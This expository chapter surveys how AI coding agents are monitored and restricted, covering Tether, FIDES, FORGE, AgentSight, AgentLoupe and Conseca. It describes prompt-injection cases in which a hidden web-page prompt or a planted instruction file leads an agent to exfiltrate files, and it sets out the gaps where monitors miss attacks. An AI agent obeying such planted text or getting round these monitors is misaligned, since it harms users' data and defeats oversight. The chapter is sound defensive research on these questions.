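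### Tether's trial runs

Data flows are hard to follow when an agent writes and runs its own scripts. A monitor often cannot predict what a command will do from reading it, and running the command to find out may cause the harm. In *Tether* (November 2026), Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities address this with a system that runs each command on trial and makes its effects permanent only if a policy allows them.

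The trial runs in a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A local proxy holds the command's outgoing network requests. Tether records the system calls of the command and of every program it starts, and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. A monitor compares these actions with the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

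For each file *r*, Tether stores a label σ(r). It also keeps a label T for the agent's working memory, meaning everything the model has read so far. These are some of the translations, leaving out a term for the label of the destination folder:

| What the process did | Abstract action | Change of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read file *r* and printed output for the agent | Read *r* | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
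| Read one file *s*, then overwrote file *d* | Copy *s* to *d* | σ(d) becomes σ(s) |
| Read several files, then overwrote file *d* | Concatenate them into *d* | σ(d) becomes the join of their labels |
| Wrote to file *d* without reading any file | Write to *d* | σ(d) becomes σ(d) ⊔ T |
| Read file *s*, then sent data to a host | Upload *s* | None |

The main example in the paper resembles Maria's. An agent may read a company's inventory for local checks and may upload a status report to a code host, but it must not upload the inventory. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive and the report with the label Public, where Public ⊑ Sensitive. A simplified policy has one rule: allow an upload of file *s* only if σ(s) ⊑ Public. The agent proposes three commands:

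| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Public label replaced by Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical and produce the same kinds of system call and the same abstract action, so a check on the process, file name and operation would treat them alike. Tether can distinguish them because the label keeps the relevant part of the history. Copying the inventory is harmless in itself, and the policy allows it.

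With labels, a single rule handles chains of any length. A monitor could instead search a log of past events for a copy of the inventory, but that works poorly for longer chains. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules over the history of an agent's actions. If *m* different actions can copy data, a Dogwood policy that follows up to *k* copies needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three such actions and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and none of them would catch a chain of five copies. One broad rule against uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block unrelated files.

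When translating system calls into abstract actions, Tether cautiously assumes that if a process reads one file and later writes another, the written data came from the first file. System calls don't show whether it did. In task 2, if the tests read the inventory and then write the test report, the report becomes Sensitive and Tether refuses to upload it. This stops a failing test from leaking inventory records to the code host, but it also blocks a report that says only how many tests passed.

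Task 1 fails as well, because the inventory is Sensitive from the start. Tether has no action for declassification. Sistla and colleagues say they left it out only because their policy did not need it, and it would be easy to add. Until it is added, somebody has to relabel the inventory or change the policy before task 1 begins.

### How well Tether worked

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each proposed action. They replayed recorded runs of coding agents from the benchmarks MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. The agent had an ordinary software task in every run and also had a harmful side task in some. In one version of the comparison, the reviewing model also received Tether's policy in writing.

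| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs wrongly blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Of the harmful runs, 199 came from MonitoringBenchHonest and 145 from LinuxArena. Tether got a perfect score, but on LinuxArena the language model with the written policy interfered with fewer harmless runs.

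The figures cover only "in scope" runs, in which every action took place in the foreground, where Tether could record it, and was of a kind Tether can translate. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that break no rule about flows or access, such as a malicious change to code the agent is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs need a language model to judge their content, and no formal monitor could handle them. The researchers also left out runs they could not replay in full or whose outside services they could not imitate.

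Tether can still intercept many of the excluded runs by forbidding all background processes and databases. That would cover another 36.3 per cent of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 per cent on LinuxArena. But such a ban blocks useful queries along with harmful ones, and plenty of ordinary software work needs a database.

False alarms may also be more common outside the benchmarks, because the policy was fitted to them. The researchers wrote it with help from a language model, then repeatedly tried it on benchmark runs and revised it until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. Even at the reported rate, which averages 4.7 per cent over both benchmarks, false alarms would outnumber real ones in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 47 false alarms for each attack stopped.

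All tasks shared the same 24 rules, but Sistla and colleagues used each task's description to set its labels and its lists of permitted files and hosts. They allowed writes to a normally protected folder only for tasks that required them. They used no information about the harmful side tasks. This is a fair way to test the monitor, and it built each task's purpose into the settings. A person or program had to read the description and work out what the task needed before Tether could enforce anything.

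Tether's strongest advantage over a language model is that people can prove properties of its policy. The researchers proved seven guarantees in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by computer. One is that, in any run the policy allows, Sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services. The proofs cover action sequences of any length, but the actions are abstract, and the proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into them correctly.

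The researchers checked the translation by generating file operations with known correct labels and comparing those labels with the ones Tether assigned. They also had an AI agent try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as they repaired the gaps the agent had found. That is good evidence of improvement, though ten tasks in a simple artificial environment cannot show that no gaps remain.

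Tether is still a prototype. The tool it uses to record system calls slowed the experiments considerably, and Tether decrypts web traffic only for the services that the researchers imitated. Like other monitors that follow one run at a time, it cannot guarantee that there are no implicit flows.

### Flow control on tool calls

Other systems track flows between an agent's messages and tool calls instead of between files and processes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two kinds of label that these systems often use: public or secret for confidentiality, and trusted or untrusted for integrity. Trusted data may flow into untrusted data but not the reverse, so text from a web page cannot become as trusted as the user's request.

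Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES on this basis. It can require that no untrusted data has influenced a consequential tool call, and that every recipient of data is allowed to read it. To keep an agent useful under these rules, FIDES stores untrusted or confidential results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name and can pass on the contents without reading them. To forward three emails to a colleague, for instance, it needs the colleague's name but not the emails' contents.

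If the task depends on the contents, a separate model without tools can examine them and return an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on it. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, when it enforced suitable policies. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, also keeps untrusted data away from the planning model, and separates the plan from the data it operates on.

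*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which can monitor existing agents without changing how they plan. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Before an action runs, FORGE checks rules against this graph. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the events that may have influenced it include both untrusted text and sensitive data.

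All three work well when each tool has a known effect, such as sending an email. Like other checks in the harness, they cannot follow data through a script, which Tether does using system calls. But they can track a single email or field in a result, while the kernel handles only files and streams of bytes.

### When labels spread too far

Labels tend to accumulate, which can lead to over-tainting. Each join is at least as restrictive as the labels that went into it, so after enough steps nearly everything may be labeled secret or untrusted, and the rules then block useful work.

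In Asbestos, a web server process that handled requests from many users would soon carry all their labels and then be unable to reply to any of them. Efstathopoulos and colleagues solved this by dividing a process into "event processes", each with its own label and private memory for one user. This took little memory, about one and a half pages per user. It works because one user's request seldom needs another user's data.

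An agent's context is much harder to divide. A model may use anything it has read in anything it writes next, so a cautious system has to give each output the join of all the labels in the context. None of Tether's actions lowers the label T, so once the agent has printed a Sensitive file, the policy in the experiments blocks every later upload to an outside host, even of a public file. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 arose because a command such as a search of the whole disk opened secret files, whether or not the agent needed them.

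Palumbo and colleagues measured how much work such rules can block. They ran an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on AgentDojo five times, each time with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. In all three arrangements below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself helps against planted instructions.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
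|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With FIDES's flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| With FORGE's own rules | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The flow rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but also more than half of the useful work. This result shows how an ordinary agent performs under the rules alone. It does not measure FIDES as a whole, because the agent did not use FIDES's method of hiding data in variables, which is designed to reduce this kind of blocking.

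FORGE's own rules recovered much of the lost work at almost the same level of security. They can allow an action even after the agent has read untrusted text, if the user asked for its effect and the recipient or target comes from an acceptable source, so part of the improvement came from comparing the action with the user's request. Palumbo and colleagues require someone to write these rules before the run, and the guarantees hold only if the rules express what the user wants.

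### Harm without a forbidden flow

Some misuse happens without data leaving the places it is allowed to be. Suppose Maria asks her agent to delete last year's test reports and it deletes this year's. The deletion reveals nothing secret to the public, so confidentiality rules don't prevent it. Nor do they prevent a bookshop employee from reusing delivery addresses for advertising, because the addresses stay among people who may have them and only their use has changed.

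Integrity labels prevent some wrong deletions. If the agent chose the files because of a planted instruction, FIDES can refuse the call because untrusted text influenced it. Tether's policy forbids deleting protected system files for any reason, apart from listed exceptions. Neither helps if the agent read only Maria's own request, misunderstood it and deleted ordinary files in her project folder. Every label is then correct, and the agent has permission to delete files there.

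Malicious changes to code fall into the same group when the agent's task is to edit that code, because a repair and a sabotaged repair both read the project and write to the same file. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with a trusted language model to examine what such an action means. The guarantees would then depend on that model's judgement being right.

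## Reading intent from system calls and recording what prompted them

To tell a repair from sabotage, someone has to work out what the agent was trying to do. The easiest evidence to get is the trace, the ordered list of system calls that the agent's processes made. Researchers have searched traces for signs of misuse since the 1990s. Newer tools for AI agents also record the messages that came before the calls.

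### Why a trace leaves intent open

Different tasks can produce the same trace, as Maria's two tasks did when the agent uploaded the inventory in both. Bayes' rule shows what an observer can learn in such a case. Let τ be the trace, q₁ the explanation that the user asked for the upload, and q₂ the explanation that the agent followed a planted instruction. Then

P(q₁ | τ) / P(q₂ | τ) = [P(τ | q₁) / P(τ | q₂)] × [P(q₁) / P(q₂)]

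The last fraction gives the odds before anyone looks at the trace. If the trace is equally likely under both explanations, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A more detailed trace helps only if the added details are more likely under one explanation than the other.

An observer who knows that planted instructions are rare would guess q₁ and usually be right. But the observer would guess q₁ every time this trace appeared, including whenever a successful attack produced it.

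One task can also produce many traces. *AgentSight* gives the example of a request to find and fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent might open a few source files, start a compiler and run some tests, or it might search the project's history and change one line of a settings file. Calculating P(τ | q) requires knowing how often the agent produces each trace for each request, and nobody has such figures for open-ended work. The planning-based audit of purpose needs a model of the task for much the same reason.

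The system call trace doesn't include the user's request, because the harness sends it to the model over an encrypted connection and the kernel handles only the encrypted bytes. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, give the example of a write to the file where Linux keeps its scheduled jobs. The write is harmless if the user asked for a nightly backup but alarming if the user asked for a summary of an email.

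Even conclusions simpler than intent can go beyond what a trace records. In *SoK*, a survey of intrusion detection, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) work through a case in which a process on one computer reads a file of passwords, someone logs in to a second computer, and data later leaves the second computer. The records establish each of those events, but not that the login used a password from the file or that the departing data came from the first computer. Those links are guesses, and an investigator who also explains why someone did all this adds another.

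### What undecidability rules out

A monitor could instead examine a script before the agent runs it, but Rice's theorem (1953) limits what this can establish. The theorem concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example "This agent only accesses approved APIs", where an API is an interface through which a program uses a service.

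The proof for Maria's inventory is short. Suppose an algorithm U could tell, for any program, whether that program ever uploads the inventory. Take any program P and input x, and write a new program:

```
run P on x, with its network access switched off
upload the inventory
```

The new program uploads the inventory if and only if P finishes. U could therefore be used to determine, for any program P and input x, whether P finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so U cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies this kind of construction, which it credits to Alfonseca and colleagues, to software that decides which programs an agent may run.

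The theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. Many individual scripts are still easy to judge, and a checker can refuse any script it cannot prove safe. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) stresses that any approximation must miss some violations, block some harmless programs, or both. Missed violations are much worse for security, because a checker whose only errors are blocking harmless programs still protects the inventory.

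*The Two Boundaries* also states that the theorem applies when the agent can write programs in a general-purpose language and the rule concerns what those programs do. An agent that can only choose from a short list of fixed operations does not meet the first condition. Strictly speaking, neither does a real computer, because its memory is finite, but checking all its possible states would take far too long to be useful.

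The theorem also doesn't prevent a system from enforcing a rule while the program runs. A firewall can keep an agent to approved services without predicting anything, by blocking each unapproved connection when the program requests it. So the property that *Intent-Driven Computing* gives as its example is fairly simple to enforce, even though it is impossible to predict in general. The paper's objection that runtime monitors observe effects after the damage may be done is true of a monitor that only keeps a log, but a reference monitor decides before the kernel acts.

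*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies exactly which rules a system can enforce by watching a program run. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether the program complied, and a compliant run must not contain a violation at any earlier point. The rule "Never send the inventory to the code host" meets both conditions, but "Send the inventory only if Maria asked for it" fails the first unless the sequence includes her request.

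Undecidability is therefore not the main obstacle to checking purpose. Rice's theorem deals with properties that two programs share whenever they behave identically, but Maria's two runs behave identically and only one of them is wrong. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not tell which one without knowing what she had asked for.

### Normal behaviour as a list of short sequences

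Detectors have mostly looked for unusual behaviour rather than intent. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues were inspired by how the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They recorded a program's system calls in normal use and listed which calls followed which at short distances. Any later combination that was not on the list counted as a mismatch.

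In their small example, this is a normal trace:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call `mmap` maps a file into memory, and `getrlimit` asks for a resource limit.) With a distance of up to three calls, the trace gives this list:

| Call | Next call | Two calls later | Three calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
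| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

If a new trace has `open` in place of the second `mmap`, four of its pairs are missing from the list. For example, `open` never directly followed `open` in the normal trace. A trace of L calls has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs of calls at most k positions apart, here 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The mismatch rate is therefore 4/18, or 22 per cent.

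Forrest and colleagues applied this mainly to sendmail, a mail program that ran with the rights of the administrator account. They sent 112 varied messages through it and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the resulting list had only about 1,500 entries, and new ones almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. They also tested lpr, a printing program, against a list of its own. These are their results for the six-call window:

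| What happened | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Successful attack through a special mail option | 4.1% |
| Successful attack through the logging system, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Successful attack through an old mail address | 0.3% |
| Successful attack on the printing program | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on the mail program | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mailboxes forwarding to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

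Every attack produced some mismatches, which was impressive for such a simple method. But the harmless settings mistake in the last row scored higher than several successful attacks. Ordinary runs of other programs, such as a web server or a file-transfer program, differed from the sendmail list by 4.8 to 32.1 per cent. The method was therefore much better at recognising which program was running than at detecting whether anyone was misusing it.

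The list would not separate Maria's tasks because it ignores the arguments of system calls, so opening the inventory looks the same as opening the test report. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss intruders who log in with somebody else's password, as well as attacks that cause no unusual error in the program. They said the method worked because a program's code seldom changes, so its calls occur at fixed places. The calls of an agent that writes a new script for each task lack this regularity.

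### Why most alarms are false

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to this problem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(¬I) · P(A | ¬I)]

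Axelsson assumed a small office whose computers log 1,000,000 records a day and suffer two attempted intrusions, each of which affects ten records. That gives P(I) = 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002. Suppose the detector flags 70 per cent of the records that belong to intrusions, which is 14 a day. The false alarms then depend on how often it flags one of the 999,980 harmless records:

| Harmless records flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
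|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | About 10,000 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | About 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | About 10 | 58% |

Catching every intrusion would raise the last figure only from 58 to 67 per cent. Axelsson acknowledged that his input numbers were estimates. His main conclusion, that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate when attacks are rare, holds even if those numbers change greatly. He expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

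### Current detectors

Researchers still study sequences of system calls. *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025) explains that deep learning can find complicated patterns in long sequences without people specifying them, but often needs too much computing power to run in real time on small devices. Much other recent research builds a provenance graph, whose points are processes, files and network connections and whose lines are the recorded interactions between them. A model learns what normal graphs look like and gives unusual parts a high score.

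Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five such detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. New file names, commands and network addresses appeared on one computer every day. During a week of ordinary use of that computer, three detectors wrongly flagged more than 23 per cent of what they examined. One cause was a user who downloaded many pictures during an online meeting, which nobody had done while the detectors were being trained.

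In another test, an attacker was already stealing information from a computer when the service began monitoring it. The best detector, Nodlink, found on average 11.4 of the 12 malicious processes. It also flagged about 1,543 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms were genuine. Another detector, Orthrus, raised hardly any false alarms but found none of the malicious items. Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false-alarm rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent by grouping similar processes and treating frequent ones as harmless, which saves work but still leaves a great many alarms.

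Unfamiliar activity was much more common on a real computer than in an older public benchmark. In the benchmark, over 96 per cent of processes had less than a fifth of their records unfamiliar. On the real computer, only about 65 per cent did, and about one process in five had only unfamiliar records. The intent of an agent that invents its own steps would probably be even harder to read.

It is also unclear what the learned models pick up. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a list of the program names and file paths seen in training, which flags anything new. At the thresholds chosen in advance, the list got the best F1 score on all four datasets. F1 combines the share of attack processes found with the share of flagged processes that were part of an attack.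 On the dataset with the most complete records, lowering the threshold of the researchers' own model raised its F1 from 0.25 to 0.62, above the list's 0.27. Richer records can therefore help a richer model, but much of the measured success elsewhere requires only checking whether a program is new.

A search for unusual traces will also miss harmful activity that looks normal. For example, Maria's agent might upload files to the code host every day, so the wrongful upload in task 2 would look routine in its log.

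### Joining messages to system calls

*AgentSight* records the agent's exchanges with the model, which the trace lacks. It attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic, so it can copy each message before encryption and each reply after decryption. Other probes in the kernel record when processes start, open files and make connections. A filter keeps only the events of the agent's process and its descendants.

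The software then has to decide which system calls belong to which reply. It uses three kinds of evidence:

- **Ancestry:** the process that made the call descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the call came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call.

A second language model receives the joined record and instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

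In the main test, the user asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt that presented stealing a system file as a build step. The agent read the file and sent it to an outside server. *AgentSight* recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave a high attack score and classified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. In a different test, it traced an agent's wasted spending to a search that the agent kept repeating with the same wrong arguments.

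Recording slowed the agent by 2.9 per cent on average, over three tasks with three runs each. The samples are very small, but the slowdown is evidently modest.

Joining the recorded events is less certain than recording them. If two agents run side by side, replies to both may arrive within the same half second. Several folders may contain a file called `report.txt`. A script that waits a minute before acting falls outside the time window, though its process ancestry may still connect it to the agent. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe for cases where ancestry fails too.

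### Identifiers that travel with files

AgentLoupe also copies messages to and from the model, and it gives each new, independent prompt a number. The kernel-side part of the tool attaches this number to the agent's process and passes it on according to fixed rules:

| Event | What happens to the number |
|---|---|
| A numbered process starts another process | The new process receives it |
| A numbered process writes to a file | The file receives it |
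| A process opens or executes a numbered file | The process receives it |
| A numbered process connects or sends data through a socket | The socket receives it |
| A process receives data through a numbered socket | The process receives it |

The numbers work like the sensitivity labels of information-flow control, except that they record where something came from and don't block anything. Like those labels, they can spread too far. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new number at each independent prompt, even if the process has already picked up an old one from a file, and logs a link between the old and new numbers. An older number cannot replace a newer one, and a process cannot take on a number from another session. The log still shows the transfers these rules prevented.

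Bao and colleagues tested the tool on a scheduled job. With an invented number, the case runs as follows:

1. An attacker asks the agent to set up a job that will run every hour. The request gets the number 7.
2. The agent writes a script and an entry in the system's schedule. Both files receive the number 7, and the agent exits.
3. An hour later, the system's scheduler opens the schedule and executes the script. The scheduler does not descend from the agent, but its new process receives the number 7 from the files.
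4. The script opens a network connection, and the record of that connection also carries the number 7.

An investigator who starts from the suspicious connection can look up the number and find the request. *AgentSight* would miss this connection because the scheduler is outside the agent's process family and the hour's delay far exceeds the half-second window.

A second test had two sessions. In the first, the agent wrote a harmful standing instruction into a file that coding agents read when they start. In the second, a user made an ordinary request, and the agent ran a command the user had never mentioned. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

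The added tracking has a price. Bao and colleagues ran three tasks five times each, with both tools on the same computer:

| Task | Slowdown with *AgentSight* | Slowdown with AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Read and describe a project | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Write a program | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compile a project | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Nobody has measured how often the numbers create false links or miss real ones, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a backup program that opens every file on the disk touches files that the agent wrote, so its later actions may carry the agent's number. Tether's inference from system calls has the same weakness. Two successful case studies show that AgentLoupe can follow a long chain, but not how many false chains it would draw in a month of ordinary use.

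Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, present a narrower tool that records no messages at all. It gives every process and file a marker m, which is 1 if the item has a connection with the agent and 0 otherwise. When influence passes from u to v, the marker of v becomes

m(v) ∨ m(u)

so it turns to 1 if either was 1 and never returns to 0. Influence passes from a process to the processes it starts, from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it. It also passes from a process that ends to its parent, in case the parent uses the result.

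AgentLoupe passes its number on as soon as a process opens a file, whereas Agent-Warden avoids some false links by waiting until a read has returned data. The rule about parent processes adds other false links, as Cui and colleagues concede, because a parent may ignore what its child produced.

The test of Agent-Warden used a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. Each of the tool's two versions ran 30 times on each of two types of computer, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. This shows that the tool applies its rules reliably, but every run used the same prepared scenario, so the results do not measure how many false links it makes elsewhere. The slowdown was between 0.2 and 3.5 per cent, although the workload was different from those used to test the other two tools.

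| | *AgentSight* | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records messages to and from the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joins events by | Ancestry, timing and matching text | Numbers on processes, files and sockets | One marker on processes and files |
| Follows a file to an unrelated later process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can name the request behind an action | Yes, by inference | Yes | No |
| Measured rate of false links | None | None | None |

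Agent-Warden's markers disappear when the computer restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory. The tool also misses some ways of exchanging data, including files that a program maps into memory. An investigator with only its record could trace a suspicious action to an agent, but would have to find the request that prompted it somewhere else.

### What the record proves

If AgentLoupe recorded Maria's second task and the agent followed the planted instruction, the record would contain her request to publish only the test report, the planted text (because the harness sent it to the model), the model's reply with the upload command, and the upload. Under AgentLoupe's rules, the upload would be labeled with the number of Maria's request, since the agent was still working on that request when it read the planted text. A reviewer could use that number to trace the upload to her request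 and see that the request ruled it out.

The tool correctly shows that the request came first and that an unbroken chain connects it to the upload, but it doesn't show whether the upload served the request. To determine that, someone has to read the words "only the test report" and notice that the inventory is something else.

It is harder to establish what caused an action than to establish the order of events. Any part of the text in the model's context may have contributed to its reply, and a log of a single run provides nothing to compare it with. An investigator could rerun the task many times with and without the planted text and compare how often the agent uploads the inventory. AISI's researchers did something similar when they varied the notes from which Mythos 5 resumed its work.

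The record is still much better evidence than the trace alone. The system calls were the same however task 2 went wrong, but the messages would usually differ. They would contain the planted text if the agent had followed a planted instruction, a command naming the folder if a script had packed everything, and perhaps a remark about an "appendix" if the agent had mistaken which file Maria meant. Whoever has to prevent a repeat needs to know which of these happened. A complete record would also give the planning-based audit the log and the stated task it needs, but not the model of everything the agent could have done instead.

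*AgentSight* calls the decrypted messages an "intent stream", a term that doesn't distinguish Maria's request from the agent's own account of what it is doing. If that account contains bad reasons, as Mythos 5's did, logging them doesn't make them true.

All this assumes the log is sound. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on recent detectors and found that 28 trusted the recorded evidence or left out tampering. None of the 38 said which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. Heinzl and Nissl also warn against treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 kilobytes of a message in one piece and marks the record when it has lost some of the text. If the lost text contained the planted instruction, the agent would appear to have started the upload unprompted.

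### A second model as a witness

Both *AgentSight* and AgentLoupe use another language model to compare the request with the actions. This is sensible in one respect, because the comparison depends on the meaning of ordinary sentences, which fixed rules handle badly, and no person could read every log.

The model's verdict is an interpretation of the evidence, so its value depends on how often such verdicts are right. *AgentSight* reports case studies but no error rates. AgentLoupe's model reported confidence of 0.95 in the scheduled-job case and 0.90 in the case with two sessions. Those scores could be read as probabilities if findings scored at 0.95 proved correct about 95% of the time, but Bao and colleagues have not yet tested this. They list the accuracy of the model's analysis among the open problems.

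Axelsson's arithmetic also applies to these models. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) compared several models as judges of agents' behaviour and found that models with similar overall scores across all possible thresholds performed differently at low false-alarm rates, the only range in which a busy security team could use them.

The judge may also read text that an attacker wrote. In *AgentSight*'s main test, the hidden prompt described the theft as part of the build, and the judge was given that description. It did not mislead the judge, but a better excuse or a different model might produce a different result. Withholding the retrieved text and the agent's reasoning from the judge would remove the excuse, but it would also remove honest explanations, such as a note that the build needs an unusual file.

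A verdict is more useful if a person can check it. AgentLoupe's model lists the events that support each finding, so an investigator can look at the upload and the request directly and disregard the confidence score. Heinzl and Nissl would go further and attach to each conclusion the records behind it, the rules used to interpret them and the assumptions it depends on. None of the systems they surveyed does this.

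Checking and the model's analysis both take time. *AgentSight* runs the second model separately so that the agent does not have to wait for it. The inventory may already be on the code host by the time a finding arrives.

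## Writing a separate policy for each task

To prevent harmful actions, several research groups write a task policy before the agent starts, then check each action against it. A task policy is the set of actions allowed for one task, and it has to come from some evidence of what the user wants.

### A click on a trusted button

On a phone, a click can provide that evidence. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that users grant permissions through the clicks they make anyway. In this design, an app that needs the camera leaves room on the screen for a camera button that belongs to a trusted part of the system, instead of drawing its own. When the user presses the button, the system lets that app take a picture without separately asking for permission.

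The click is good evidence only if the user saw the real button and pressed it. So the kernel stops the app from changing the button's appearance and disables the button if anything covers it. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so a malicious app can't put it under a finger that is about to press something else. The kernel also checks that the click comes from the user's mouse, keyboard or touchscreen.

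Roesner and colleagues wanted to replace two older ways of granting permissions. Some systems ask for all permissions when the user installs an app. Few users read these requests carefully, and accepting them gives the app permanent access. Other systems interrupt the user to ask for permission when the app first tries to use a resource. A user who has just chosen to take a photo finds this request pointless and learns to ignore others like it.

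A click shows that the user wanted a particular app to use a particular resource at that moment. It does not limit what the app does afterwards with data like a photo. The researchers leave that to other methods, such as information-flow control.

An agent works with much less evidence of this kind. Maria types "publish only the test report" once, and the agent may then open fifty files and run a dozen commands without another click. The only evidence that she wanted any of these accesses is one sentence, written before anyone knew which accesses the task would need. They resemble a phone app's background accesses, which *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends authorising separately from those that follow a click. Unlike a click on a camera button, though, Maria's sentence also sets a limit, because "only" rules out publishing anything else.

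### From a request to a list of allowed actions

Conseca, a system from Google that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe, turns such a sentence into a policy:

1. Conseca passes the user's request to a language model, together with the documentation of the agent's tools and any context the developer trusts, such as the user's name and the names of files and folders.
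2. For each tool, the model writes down whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why.
3. The agent starts work and may read anything it needs, including text from strangers.
4. Before each action, ordinary code compares the action with the policy. If the code refuses the action, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else.

The model that writes the policy never receives the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted in them cannot influence the policy. The checker in step 4 does not use a language model, so no text can cause it to make an exception.

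In one example, Alice asks her agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. This is the policy for two of the tools, in outline:

| Tool | May the agent use it? | Conditions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | The sender contains "alice", the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent" | Alice needs to send urgent replies to people on the work email list |
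| Delete email | No | | The task does not involve deleting emails |

The policy would stop a planted instruction to delete Alice's mail or send it to an ordinary outside address. But the reason given for the policy mentions people on the work email list, while the condition accepts any address that contains "@work.com", even one at "work.com.example.org". No condition covers the text of the message, so the agent could send something confidential to the wrong colleague under the subject "urgent". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for conditions and rely on experts to check that the conditions match the reasons.

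They tried Conseca on 20 tasks with files and email on a Linux computer, such as backing up important files by email. Every task needed some judgement, for instance about which files were important. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now very old. The figures are averages over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Did it refuse inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
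| Permissive: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive: no changes to anything | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent completed about as many tasks under Conseca as under the permissive policy. Under both policies, it failed about two tasks because the policy blocked steps that the task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before filling it, and this basic agent could not find another way. The agent completed no tasks under the restrictive policy, but that result is less informative because every task required changing something.

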